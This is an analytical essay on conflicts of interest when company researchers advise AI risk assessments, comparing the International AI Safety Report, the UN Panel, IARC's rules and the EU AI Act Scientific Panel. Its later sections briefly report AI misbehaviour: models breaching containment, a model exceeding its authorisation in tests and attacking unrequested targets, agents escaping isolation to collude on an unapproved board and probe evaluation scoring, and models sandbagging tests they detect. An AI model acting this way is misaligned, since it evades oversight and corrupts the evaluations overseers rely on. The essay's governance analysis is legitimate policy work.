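The interim edition uses the same wording for Paul Christiano, who left for the US government's AI Safety Institute, so the notes may show only that the organisers wanted to list affiliations accurately. Even so, they thought readers should know that Fung's advice came before her job at Meta. Readers cannot tell from the note whether she was already discussing the job while she advised. The 2024 rules do not require a cooling-off period between serving on a body and working for a company, in either order.

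The panel of government nominees follows a different standard. Three of the 33 panellists for the first full edition held company posts: Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, nominated by Japan; José Ramón López Portillo of LobsterTel, nominated by Mexico; and Dominic Ligot of CirroLytix, a data analytics firm, nominated by the Philippines. Kitano had also been Japan's nominee for the interim edition. In July 2025, while the second edition was in preparation, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice still listed Kitano and López Portillo, but the Philippines had yet to name a replacement for Ligot.

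None of these companies competes at the frontier, so the conflicts are milder than Fung's would have been. Still, it is odd that a Sony executive could have a dissent printed, while a professor's move to Meta needed a note explaining that she had advised before the move. This is probably because governments choose the panellists, while the chair chooses the advisers. The 2024 rules leave nominations to the countries and do not let the chair reject a nominee for working at a company.

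The line is even less clear for the informal reviewers, because the second edition does not list their employers. They include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, Allan Dafoe, who has led work on AI governance at Google DeepMind, and Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM. All three companies also appear, in some form, on the list of industry reviewers. If these people commented on early drafts, as Clare's description suggests, company employees gave the writers feedback before their employers did. They may well have been the best people to ask, but a reader who checks only the industry list would think that companies first became involved at the consolidated draft.

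Some writers come from organisations that depend on developers in other ways. Charlotte Stix, a writer on the second edition, works for Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception and has examined some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. Such an evaluator needs developers' goodwill to get access to their models, whether or not the developers also pay for the work.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, supplied two writers to the first full edition. OpenAI funded Epoch's work on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but this became public only in December 2024. A month later, the first edition opened with a note in which Bengio used FrontierMath, among other tests, to show how far OpenAI's new o3 model had advanced. There is no sign that the funding affected what he wrote, and the other tests also showed an advance. But the contributor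 list gives only "Epoch AI" beside the two writers' names, with no mention of the OpenAI funding, although the 2024 rules call for transparency about contributors' interests.

Some of the people behind the Safety Report have industry affiliations. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) web page does not claim otherwise, but it does say there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The same paragraph mentions "valuable input" from industry leaders and says that the chair and writers included feedback where needed. Input that changes the text is influence, so the government could fairly have claimed only that companies had no control over the text, which the process supports.

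### Invited Specialists at the cancer agency

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, defines the advisory-only role more precisely. Its expert groups judge how strong the evidence is that a chemical, food or occupation causes cancer. Some of the people who know most about a chemical work for the companies that make it, so IARC has had to decide what they may do. It sets out its procedures in a document called the Preamble, which it amended in 2006 (IARC, 2006) and has since revised.

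Under the Preamble, an Invited Specialist is someone who has critical knowledge and experience but also a conflict of interest. IARC invites specialists when the group needs their knowledge, and they take part in discussions in subgroups and in the full session. The 2006 version also let them write background text on exposure, such as a general description of how much of a substance companies produce and what they use it for.

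Invited Specialists may not chair the meeting or a subgroup, draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the evaluation, in which the group decides how to classify the substance. For example, a chemist from a pesticide company can explain how farmers apply the product and answer questions when the group discusses a study of farm workers, but she cannot write the summary of that study or help decide whether the pesticide is "probably carcinogenic".

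IARC distinguishes this role from that of observers, who attend to watch the proceedings. Observers may speak only when the chair invites them, usually after hearing the group discuss the data, and they cannot draft or revise any part of the text. Observers and specialists may both work for companies, but IARC gives specialists more freedom to speak because the group has asked for their knowledge.

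Both must declare their interests, and these declarations can be detailed. IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) lists the participants in a meeting on the rules themselves. It discloses that the American Beverage Association had paid one participant's consulting firm to prepare comments and had covered her travel to a meeting as an observer. IARC also gave an address where anyone could report a conflict that a participant had not disclosed. The Safety Report's lists give at most a job or an employer.

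An IARC Invited Specialist is present while the group is still debating, but may comment on fewer subjects than a company that reviews the Safety Report. The company gets a finished draft and cannot join the writers' discussion, but it may comment on anything, including how dangerous its own product is. IARC names the specialist, whereas the Safety Report names only the company.

An AI panel could copy the role fairly easily on some subjects. A company engineer could describe how many people use a model, or what computing equipment it needs, and leave the section on its dangers to others. Safety testing would be harder. IARC can separate production from danger because the amount of a pesticide that a factory produces isn't evidence of whether the pesticide causes cancer. But a description of a safety test is part of the evidence about a model's dangers, because the set-up affects the result.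 If an AI panel followed the IARC rule, the engineer could explain the test aloud, but someone else would have to write the description.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a looser arrangement for the UN, which would have included advisory councils and allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. IARC's rule gives better protection because it limits what such experts do rather than how many take part. Three experts can do a lot to shape a chapter if nobody stops them from drafting the parts about their employers.

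### Comments that come too late

People on the industry side object that reviewers come in after the important decisions have been made. When IARC asked for comments on its Preamble, it wanted them in a table, each with a line number and a specific edit. One respondent in the collected comments (IARC, 2018) called this "a procedure more fitted to copy editing" and complained that it would "severely limit the scope of the review". The respondent thought the whole document needed rethinking, and a table of line edits has no obvious place for that comment.

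The Safety Report's reviewers may face a similar problem even if they can comment in any format they like. By the time they see the consolidated draft, the team has settled the chapters and their scope. A reviewer commenting on a sentence could not make a change as large as the one Bengio and colleagues made for the second edition, when they narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, "following extensive consultation". They dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on the areas of greatest uncertainty and to complement the UN Panel's broader work.

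But late review also restricts companies' critics. A civil society group that wanted a chapter on copyright was no better placed than a developer that wanted one on AI's benefits. Some developers probably welcomed the removal of copyright, since authors and publishers were suing them over it. The team did not say whom it consulted about the scope, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies asked for the change.

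The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies in the United States, objects to the restricted roles, complaining that IARC "continues to relegate experts outside of academia or research institutes to observer status", apparently on the assumption that they all have conflicts of interest. It also asked IARC to put each draft out for public comment and independent peer review, and to make its director responsible for ensuring that revisions fully addressed the comments. IARC did not agree. The council has an interest in the outcome because its members sell substances that IARC evaluates, but its complaint about blanket assumptions is fair. A toxicologist at a company that has never made the substance under review may have less at stake than a professor who has spent twenty years arguing that it is dangerous.

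The council's remedy would change the role considerably, though, because a duty to respond fully to every comment gives power to whoever sends the most comments. The Safety Report's phrase "where appropriate" is vague, but it lets a writer reject a bad comment without spending a long time on it.

### Changes that nobody can see

Critics of the industry worry, conversely, that companies can use review to soften a report without anyone noticing. A reviewer might ask to change "can" to "may", or to move a study's limitations ahead of its finding. Each request could be reasonable, but forty of them in one chapter could make a government less worried than the evidence warrants, even though every sentence would still be accurate.

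Casper's account is the best evidence of how the writers deal with this pressure. He said that he had gone through industry comments himself, and that a "very prominent AI organization" was unhappy with one paragraph but "did not succeed in getting us to change it". He did not name the organisation or describe the paragraph. This is evidence that the writers refused a powerful reviewer at least once. It is weaker evidence of how often they agreed to changes, because a writer asked about independence is likely to recall a time he refused.

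Readers cannot check how company reviewers' comments changed the report. The IPCC publishes review comments and the writers' replies, but the 2024 rules do not require the team to do so, and the second edition prints only the reviewers' names. Comparing editions doesn't help much. The interim edition credited no company reviewers and the first full edition credited 14, but the writers also had eight more months of research to cover and added new topics. If a passage on developers' safeguards became milder between the two, the cause might have been a company's comment, a better study or a different writer.

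Reviewers also have unequal resources. Google DeepMind can ask several specialists to review a chapter and give a published source for every correction, while a small charity may have one person reading the whole report in the evenings. Even if the writers judge every comment on its merits, they may make more of the changes Google DeepMind wanted because its comments were better prepared.

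## The case for excluding company researchers

An assessment body worried about company influence can exclude people from AI companies altogether, as the EU does with its Scientific Panel. Supporters of exclusion start from the old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from that company's cases, even if she is honest, because neither she nor anyone else can be sure that the shares won't affect her ruling. An engineer who helps a panel decide whether her employer's model is dangerous has the same conflict of interest.

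Company researchers who serve in a personal capacity still have a conflict of interest. Suppose an engineer will receive company stock over the next three years if she stays. If the panel's findings lead governments to delay the company's next model, her stock may lose value, and the managers who decide on her promotion will know that she signed the report. How often such pressures change an expert's conclusions is an empirical question, but judges step aside over conflicts of interest without waiting for proof that they are biased.

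A ban is also easier to enforce than a case-by-case judgement. A secretariat can quickly find out whether a candidate works for Meta. If it admits her and tries to manage the conflict of interest, it has to decide for each agenda item whether Meta has a stake, and then ask a respected colleague to leave the room. On an AI panel, Meta would have a stake in most items, since a finding about one developer's safeguards usually has implications for its rivals.

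Before the EU panel existed, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, urged the European Commission to be strict about conflicts of interest. Its letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL also warned that developers would win court challenges to the EU's decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a case that the drug company D&A Pharma had won against the Commission in March 2024.

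The warning about lawsuits applies to the EU panel much more than to the other two bodies. Nobody can sue to overturn a finding in the Safety Report, but the EU panel's members can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or impose extra duties on its developer. A developer facing those duties has a strong reason to look for an expert with a conflict of interest.

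Developers have their own reason to want company researchers excluded, because panel members may see confidential documents that the Commission has obtained from a company. OpenAI, for example, would probably not want a Google employee to read its test records.

### The rule in EU law

*Article 68* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires every expert to show "independence from any provider" of AI, take no instructions from anyone, and publicly declare their interests. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

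Article 10 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) specifies which jobs or payments make an expert dependent, which Article 68 leaves open. During the two-year term, an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) extended the ban to the time of application and left out the words about affecting independence. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription, since a subscription is a contract with a provider. The Commission almost certainly did not intend that.

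The definition of a provider is broad enough to include both OpenAI and a company that sells hearing aids with AI in them, and it would probably make all six company employees on the UN Panel ineligible. It also includes public bodies and organizations that release models free of charge. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released a language model called Apertus in 2025, so on a literal reading every professor they employ may work for a provider. The wording about affecting independence seems to let the Commission appoint those professors anyway.

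Applicants must declare other ties on a standard form. They list jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, advisory board seats and research support from the past five years, including support received by their research entity. They also list current investments worth more than €10,000 in any one company or carrying at least 5% of its votes, and any relevant interests of their spouses, children and parents.

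Commission officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they either reject the applicant or appoint her with restrictions, such as keeping her out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The EU bans current jobs and contracts but manages other interests case by case, which is less than ICCL wanted.

The Commission publishes the members' declarations, which the UN does not do for its Panel. However, the Commission takes technical measures to keep them out of search engine results. If a member joins a developer during her term, the Commission may replace her with someone from a reserve list of qualified applicants. Article 10 sets no cooling-off period for people who have just left a developer.

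### The appointments of June 2026

The call attracted hundreds of applicants, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) by Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and took part in the negotiations on the AI Act. The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026) describes them as having experience in fields that include frontier AI, technical auditing and industry. The ban does not cover past work in industry, which the Commission evidently regards as an advantage.

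Most members work at universities, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector, according to the European Commission. Ten belong to ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Five of the 60 members, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members nominated as chair, are current or former members of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. That is a lot for one centre, and suggests that not many specialists in this field work outside companies.

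The appointments do not seem to have caused a public dispute over any expert's ties. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported that the Commission faced criticism that week for choosing Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise it on industrial uses of AI. The Scientific Panel's rules do not apply to that post, so the Commission can bar a company's engineers from the panel and still take advice from the company's chair.

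### How the panel hears from companies

Industry has seats on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which also advises the Commission on the AI Act. The forum has 174 members from companies, universities and civil society, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). ICCL had suggested the forum as a place for experts whose conflicts of interest kept them off the panel.

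The panel can also invite companies to a hearing. Three members are enough to start the process, and the Commission must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions. The Safety Report does not publish what its company reviewers said, so outsiders could learn more from one hearing than from the report's whole review process.

The panel's strongest tool is a request for documents. The panel gives each task to a rapporteur, who leads the work, usually with two other members as contributors. If a third of the panel agrees, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission then issues it, the developer risks a fine for refusing or giving a false answer. Only the rapporteur and contributors may read the material, so the other members have to trust their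 account of it.

Members of the AI Act scientific panel have already helped the AI Office question developers. In November 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported that they had contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

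Unlike the EU, the UN Panel and the Safety Report cannot require developers to hand over documents. If they copied the EU's ban on company researchers, they would lose those researchers' judgement without gaining access to company documents.

### Cases near the line

A professor who works one day a week for Google DeepMind clearly cannot sit on the EU panel, because she is an employee of a provider. She would also be ineligible as a consultant, because the ban covers contracts, so she would have to give up the post before applying. Silvio Savarese of the UN Panel, who is both a professor at Stanford and the chief scientist of Salesforce, would be ineligible for the same reason.

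The ban probably does not apply to an academic whose laboratory receives a company grant or free computing credits, because the company usually makes the agreement with the university. She must declare the support, including "non-monetary support", which presumably covers credits, and the Commission then decides whether it creates a conflict of interest. Losing credits can matter more to her than losing a consultancy fee, because her whole research programme may stop if she can no longer afford to run experiments on large models.

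The form also has a question about support to the applicant's "research entity" but doesn't specify whether that means a laboratory of ten people or a university of thousands. If it means the university, almost every professor at a large technical university would have to answer yes, and the Commission would learn very little from the answer.

Evaluators who depend on developers' money are harder to classify. Suppose OpenAI pays a freelance specialist to attack its models to find weaknesses. She has a contract with a provider, and the fee could easily affect her independence, so she is ineligible. If she does the same work as an employee of a testing firm that OpenAI pays, her contract is with the firm. Article 10 as written may then let her join, although the money still comes from OpenAI. The Commission does not treat work for an evaluation organisation as disqualifying in itself, since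 it appointed Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn.

A former employee who still holds shares is eligible too, because the ban covers only current jobs and contracts. She must declare the job if she held it in the past five years, and the shares if they are worth more than €10,000. The Commission could reject her or restrict her role, but no rule requires it to, even if the shares are worth millions. Two panel members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work for OpenAI. Readers can check their declarations to see whether they still have a financial interest in the company.

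The EU's rule is clear for salaried staff but much less clear for everyone else. It depends more on the legal form of an expert's tie to a company than on how much money is involved, so a small consultancy contract can exclude an expert while a large shareholding may not. The Commission could fix the worst of these problems by limiting shareholdings and by treating a testing firm's income from developers as if the firm's staff had received it, but each change would exclude more of the people who know the models well.

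### How many academics have ties to AI companies

The number of experts that a stricter rule would exclude depends on how common company funding is in universities. Most of the available figures describe the years before 2025. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10% of those from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because they include only acknowledged funding.

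Broader definitions produce much higher numbers. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI, in which 59% had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. That study counted any such tie, whether or not a company had paid for the paper.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found a company-affiliated author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. In 2024 the share was more than a third. Only 2.68% of the papers came entirely from company-affiliated authors, so company researchers usually wrote with academics. Co-authorship is weak evidence of a financial tie, since a professor who writes a paper with a Google engineer may receive nothing for it, but she may want to work with him again.

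Researchers do not always disclose their industry ties. A study of a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), examined 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests and found that 42% had industry ties that could have been disclosed. Across all the papers studied, only 8% had an industry employee as an author, while 20% had some industry link that a reader could find in the article. A ban on employees would have missed most of these links. If AI experts omit ties as often, the EU's declarations will also be incomplete. The AI Office does check applicants' publications and other public information, but this will not reveal a grant that nobody acknowledged.

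None of these studies measures how many AI professors personally depend on company money today, but the figures suggest that a panel free of every tie would be hard to fill. That seems at odds with ICCL's letter, in which ICCL assured the Commission that an impartial panel would not be difficult to set up because public money funds the best academics. In the same letter, ICCL quoted Jonathan Kanter, then the head of US antitrust enforcement, who said that in many fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If Kanter is right about AI as well, ICCL's assurance is too optimistic.

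### The tobacco precedent

The research ICCL cited included a paper comparing big technology companies with the tobacco industry, which is subject to the strictest exclusion rule in international law. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. In 2008, the member governments adopted guidelines based on the premise that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Under the guidelines, governments should deal with tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and should keep the industry's employees off any committee that sets health policy. They should also exclude anyone else working to further the industry's interests, which makes the advice broader than the EU's ban on jobs and contracts.

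The premise fits tobacco because cigarettes kill people who use them exactly as intended, so a successful health policy has to reduce sales. Most governments do not want to reduce AI developers' sales. A developer can also profit from making a model safer, since customers do not want a product that leaks their data or deletes their files. Its interests do conflict with the public's, but over particular decisions, such as whether a finished model is too dangerous to release.

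Tobacco control also needed less help from industry than AI risk assessment does. Epidemiologists could compare smokers with non-smokers without cigarette companies' cooperation, whereas some of the evidence about frontier models exists only inside the companies that build them.

But supporters of exclusion do not need the premise, used for tobacco, that the industry's interests and the public's are irreconcilable. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case because she has an interest in the outcome, even though nobody thinks her interests are irreconcilable with justice. That reasoning is enough to keep an engineer from judging her employer's model. It is a weaker reason to exclude her from a discussion of, say, AI in farming, where supporters of a total ban have to argue that it is simple to enforce.

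### A smaller pool of experts

A ban shrinks the pool of candidates and excludes some of the people who know frontier models best. Zenner pointed out before the appointments that the best people in the field often have links to industry through research grants, testing contracts or policy work. He saw no problem as long as a decent number of members had no such ties and the panel was "impartial as a group". Article 10 is stricter and requires each expert to be independent. Zenner's standard also works less well when the panel gives a task to a rapporteur and two contributors, because two of those three could have ties to the same developer even if the panel of 60 is balanced.

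Supporters of exclusion reply that academics and former company staff can fill the gap. The EU panel is fairly good evidence for this. The Commission filled all 60 seats, and the members include former OpenAI staff and professional testers of frontier models. But former staff know how a company worked when they left. If someone left a developer just before applying in mid-2025, their inside knowledge will be about three years old when the panel's first term ends in 2028.

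A nationality quota, as well as the ban on company staff, limited the Commission's choice. At least 48 of the 60 experts had to be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and the Commission had to look for at least one from each country. Zenner doubted that every small state could supply an expert in such a new field. Eleven members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. Many frontier researchers are American, so the quota would have kept most of them off the panel even without the ban.

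Applied to the UN Panel, the same ban would remove less frontier expertise than critics might expect, because few of the panel's six company employees clearly work on frontier models. The loss would be greater if the UN recruited people who train and test the largest models.

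## How much of the needed knowledge only companies have

An assessment that excludes company researchers loses any knowledge that only they could provide. They have four kinds of knowledge, which reach outsiders in different ways.

| Kind of knowledge | Who has it | Can it reach an assessment without a company employee? |
|---|---|---|
| Published results, such as papers, test scores and the safety documents released with a model | Everyone, though companies produce much of it | Yes |
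| Unpublished data, such as internal tests, incident records and results from unreleased models | The developer and any outsider it lets in | Only if the company hands it over or the law compels it to |
| Practical skill in training and testing large models | Company staff, former staff, specialist testers and some academics | Yes for testing, less easily for training at the largest scale |
| Judgement about where research is heading | Disputed | Probably, though few studies compare insiders with outsiders |

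### Who builds the models

Companies build nearly all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them alone and five with universities, while universities built only one by themselves. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. Epoch AI picks the models by hand for reasons such as technical advance or high citation rates, so the list is incomplete and may leave out, for example, a university team that makes a small model safer.

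Companies also own most of the computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the private sector's share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A university can test a model that a company has released, but it usually can't afford to train one of the same size, let alone train two versions that differ in one part of the training to find out what made the model dangerous.

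The figures on where new AI researchers work are less clear. In 2022, about 71% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went to industry and 20% to academia, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford's index. A summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* describes a reversal, with the number of new AI doctorates in the two countries rising 22% between 2022 and 2024 and the new graduates taking jobs in academia. Without the percentages, it is hard to tell whether this means most graduates or only the additional ones. Either way, a panel can recruit from a larger pool of able scientists, but few of the new ones will have worked on a frontier model.

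### What companies publish

Published results leave out much of what an author would want to know.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the addition of secretive companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But most of the companies in both editions also scored lower in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5.

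Companies published many tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the answers can score well from memory, so someone assessing risk from the score alone cannot tell whether it reflects memory or ability. Stanford HAI found that developers had released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how long they trained them.

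Disclosure varies greatly between developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. For sharing information, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-, Meta got a D+, and DeepSeek and Mistral got a D-. These grades also take into account a company's stance on regulation and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself had organised.

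Company researchers would be most useful where their employers publish least, yet xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have no employees on the UN Panel or among the Safety Report's reviewers. Allowing company researchers to take part doesn't bring in secretive companies unless they choose to participate.

Asking companies directly can produce some of the missing information. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, 14 companies submitted reports on their own practices. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, according to Wan and colleagues. Several months of correspondence and the prospect of a published score persuaded them to disclose facts that a panel could then cite.

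### Evidence that starts inside a company

Some of the most important evidence begins as a developer's private test result. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly, could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The news alarmed governments and banks. Before then, an international panel could have learned of this ability only if Anthropic had chosen to disclose it.

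The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted two pages of its July 2026 report to this kind of ability, and its examples differ in how well outsiders could check them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Its maintainers could confirm the flaw once they had the details. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published figures showing that it fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and, with the help of such models, 423 in April 2026. Mozilla had early access to the model but does not sell it, and it knows its own browser.

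The Panel also reported that preview models scored 83.1% on CyberGym, an academic test in which models try to reproduce known software flaws across 1,507 tasks. The test is public, but Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so most researchers could not repeat the test. The strength of evidence therefore depends on whether others can check it, as well as on who produced it. Outside researchers can check a company's claim about a software flaw by looking for the flaw themselves, but they may have to take its claim about a score on trust.

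Outsiders know much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because it had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These may be among the year's most valuable test results for an assessment of loss of control. But to use them, an author would need to know what the model did, how often it did it and whether the tests were designed to provoke it. Developers usually publish a safety document when they release a model, so a model shelved as too risky may leave less public evidence than a safer one that is released.

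### The confidentiality argument

A panel might include an OpenAI engineer because she may have seen those tests, but her contract would almost certainly forbid her to describe them. If OpenAI gave her permission, it could just as well send the panel the test report, which every member could read and cite. If she talked without permission, she would risk her job, and the other members would have a claim they could not attribute to a source.

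More probably, she would keep quiet about the tests but let them affect what she argued for. She might object to a sentence saying that current AI agents stay within their instructions, and the report would be better for it. But her colleagues could not tell whether her objection came from a test result, a hunch or her employer's interests. She could also let through a reassuring sentence she knew was wrong, and nobody would find out.

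The membership of an international panel gives a company researcher further reasons to withhold information. On the UN Panel she would sit with employees of other developers, and competition law discourages rivals from exchanging confidential plans. She would also sit with experts from dozens of countries, some of them hostile to one another. A developer that has found an unpatched flaw in a power grid's software has good reason not to describe it to such a group, even if it trusts each member. She might well speak more freely to a single government tester.

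Companies' secret data is therefore a weak reason to include their researchers as members. An engineer can still contribute her skill and judgement, which her contract doesn't restrict in the same way. She may, for instance, be free to explain that developers generally keep full transcripts of their safety tests, and that a panel should ask for the transcripts as well as the summary, without revealing what her own company's transcripts contain. This kind of advice is most useful to a body that can demand documents, as the EU Scientific Panel can through the AI Office.

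Employees can also disclose information outside their companies as whistleblowers. International assessments have no established way to receive it, and companies can discourage employees from disclosing it. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising a former employer.

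### Other ways to get at company data

If employees cannot bring secret data with them, an assessment has to get it some other way. The easiest is to ask the company for documents. It can answer in writing, its lawyers can check the answer, and an author can quote it. But the company chooses what to send and may send nothing. The Future of Life Institute surveyed nine companies about matters such as outside testing and the internal use of unreleased models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

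A hearing lets the experts ask follow-up questions, which is much of what they would gain from having a company engineer on the panel. If a company writes that a model "passed" a test, a panel member can ask how many times it failed first. The UN Panel could hold hearings as the EU panel does, but it could not make companies attend.

Government institutes can produce their own evidence. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets it had not been asked to attack, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). A member of the public could not have run this test, because the released version refuses advanced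 hacking requests. Any panel can now cite the result without including an OpenAI employee.

Such testing still depends on what the developer allows. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of a method that examines a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. Outsiders can use it on a closed model only if the developer gives them much deeper access than a customer gets. Institutes also cannot test everything, and their governments have their own interests, particularly in keeping their country's companies ahead.

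A company's records show what happened when nobody was running an official test. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, examined the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

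No panel member, however experienced, could have worked that out from public information. An OpenAI employee might have known it but been unable to say so, whereas METR could publish its findings. The arrangement's weakness is that it followed a public scandal. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had much to gain from an outside account. A company faces no such pressure over an incident that no victim notices.

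Embedded evaluators from outside organisations might fill that gap by working inside a developer and seeing its tests as they happen. Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

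For an international assessment, the value of these promises will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. Evaluators who sign the same secrecy agreements as employees may make the company safer without telling the UN Panel anything. If they can publish critical findings without the company's consent, they would give a panel much of what people hope to gain from members who work at the companies, and they would have less reason to protect the company. It also matters who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them. Both companies made these promises less than a month before this was written, and neither has shown that it will keep them when a finding threatens a launch.

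### Skill outside the companies

Practical skill is held by individuals, so a panel gains it when they join. A good tester knows, for example, that a test that finds no dangerous abilities may mean very little if the model detects that it is being tested. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this "evaluation awareness" and warns that a model could deliberately do worse on such a test. Someone who has never run one might accept the low score.

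But people outside the developers also have this knowledge. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research co-wrote one of the studies on which the Panel relies for evaluation awareness, and he sits on the EU panel, which bars company employees. METR and the government institutes employ people who test frontier models every week. These testers see models from several developers, while an engineer at Google DeepMind knows mainly her own company's.

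Skill in training the largest models is much harder to find outside companies, since hardly anyone else can pay for the computers. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is one partial exception. According to Stanford HAI, its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B model matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The institute's engineers clearly understand training, but they have not had to keep a model with trillions of parameters stable on tens of thousands of chips, and some problems may appear only at that scale.

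How much an assessment needs knowledge from inside companies depends on the question. An author would want advice from someone who has managed a training run before saying whether a developer could realistically pause one halfway and inspect the model. Most chapters of an international assessment don't need such advice. Much of the UN report covers jobs, children's safety, languages and deepfakes, where the relevant specialists are economists, psychologists, linguists and lawyers, few of whom work for developers.

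Former employees can supply some of the rest, for a time. The Panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, so an engineer who left a developer a year ago has missed roughly two or three doublings. Her knowledge of how companies organise their tests will probably stay accurate longer than her knowledge of what the models can do.

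### Do insiders forecast better?

Company researchers might also have a better sense of how AI will develop. They see which experiments work and which their company has quietly dropped, and they use models months before the public does. If this helps them predict progress, their forecasts should be more accurate than other people's.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that could test this. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry answer the same questions about AI progress at regular intervals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports the first results, found no systematic differences between these groups' beliefs. This is mild evidence against the idea that people in industry have a distinct view of AI progress. But "industry" includes many people who have never worked on a frontier model, and two groups can agree and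 both be wrong. The institute does not seem to have published a comparison of forecast accuracy by employer.

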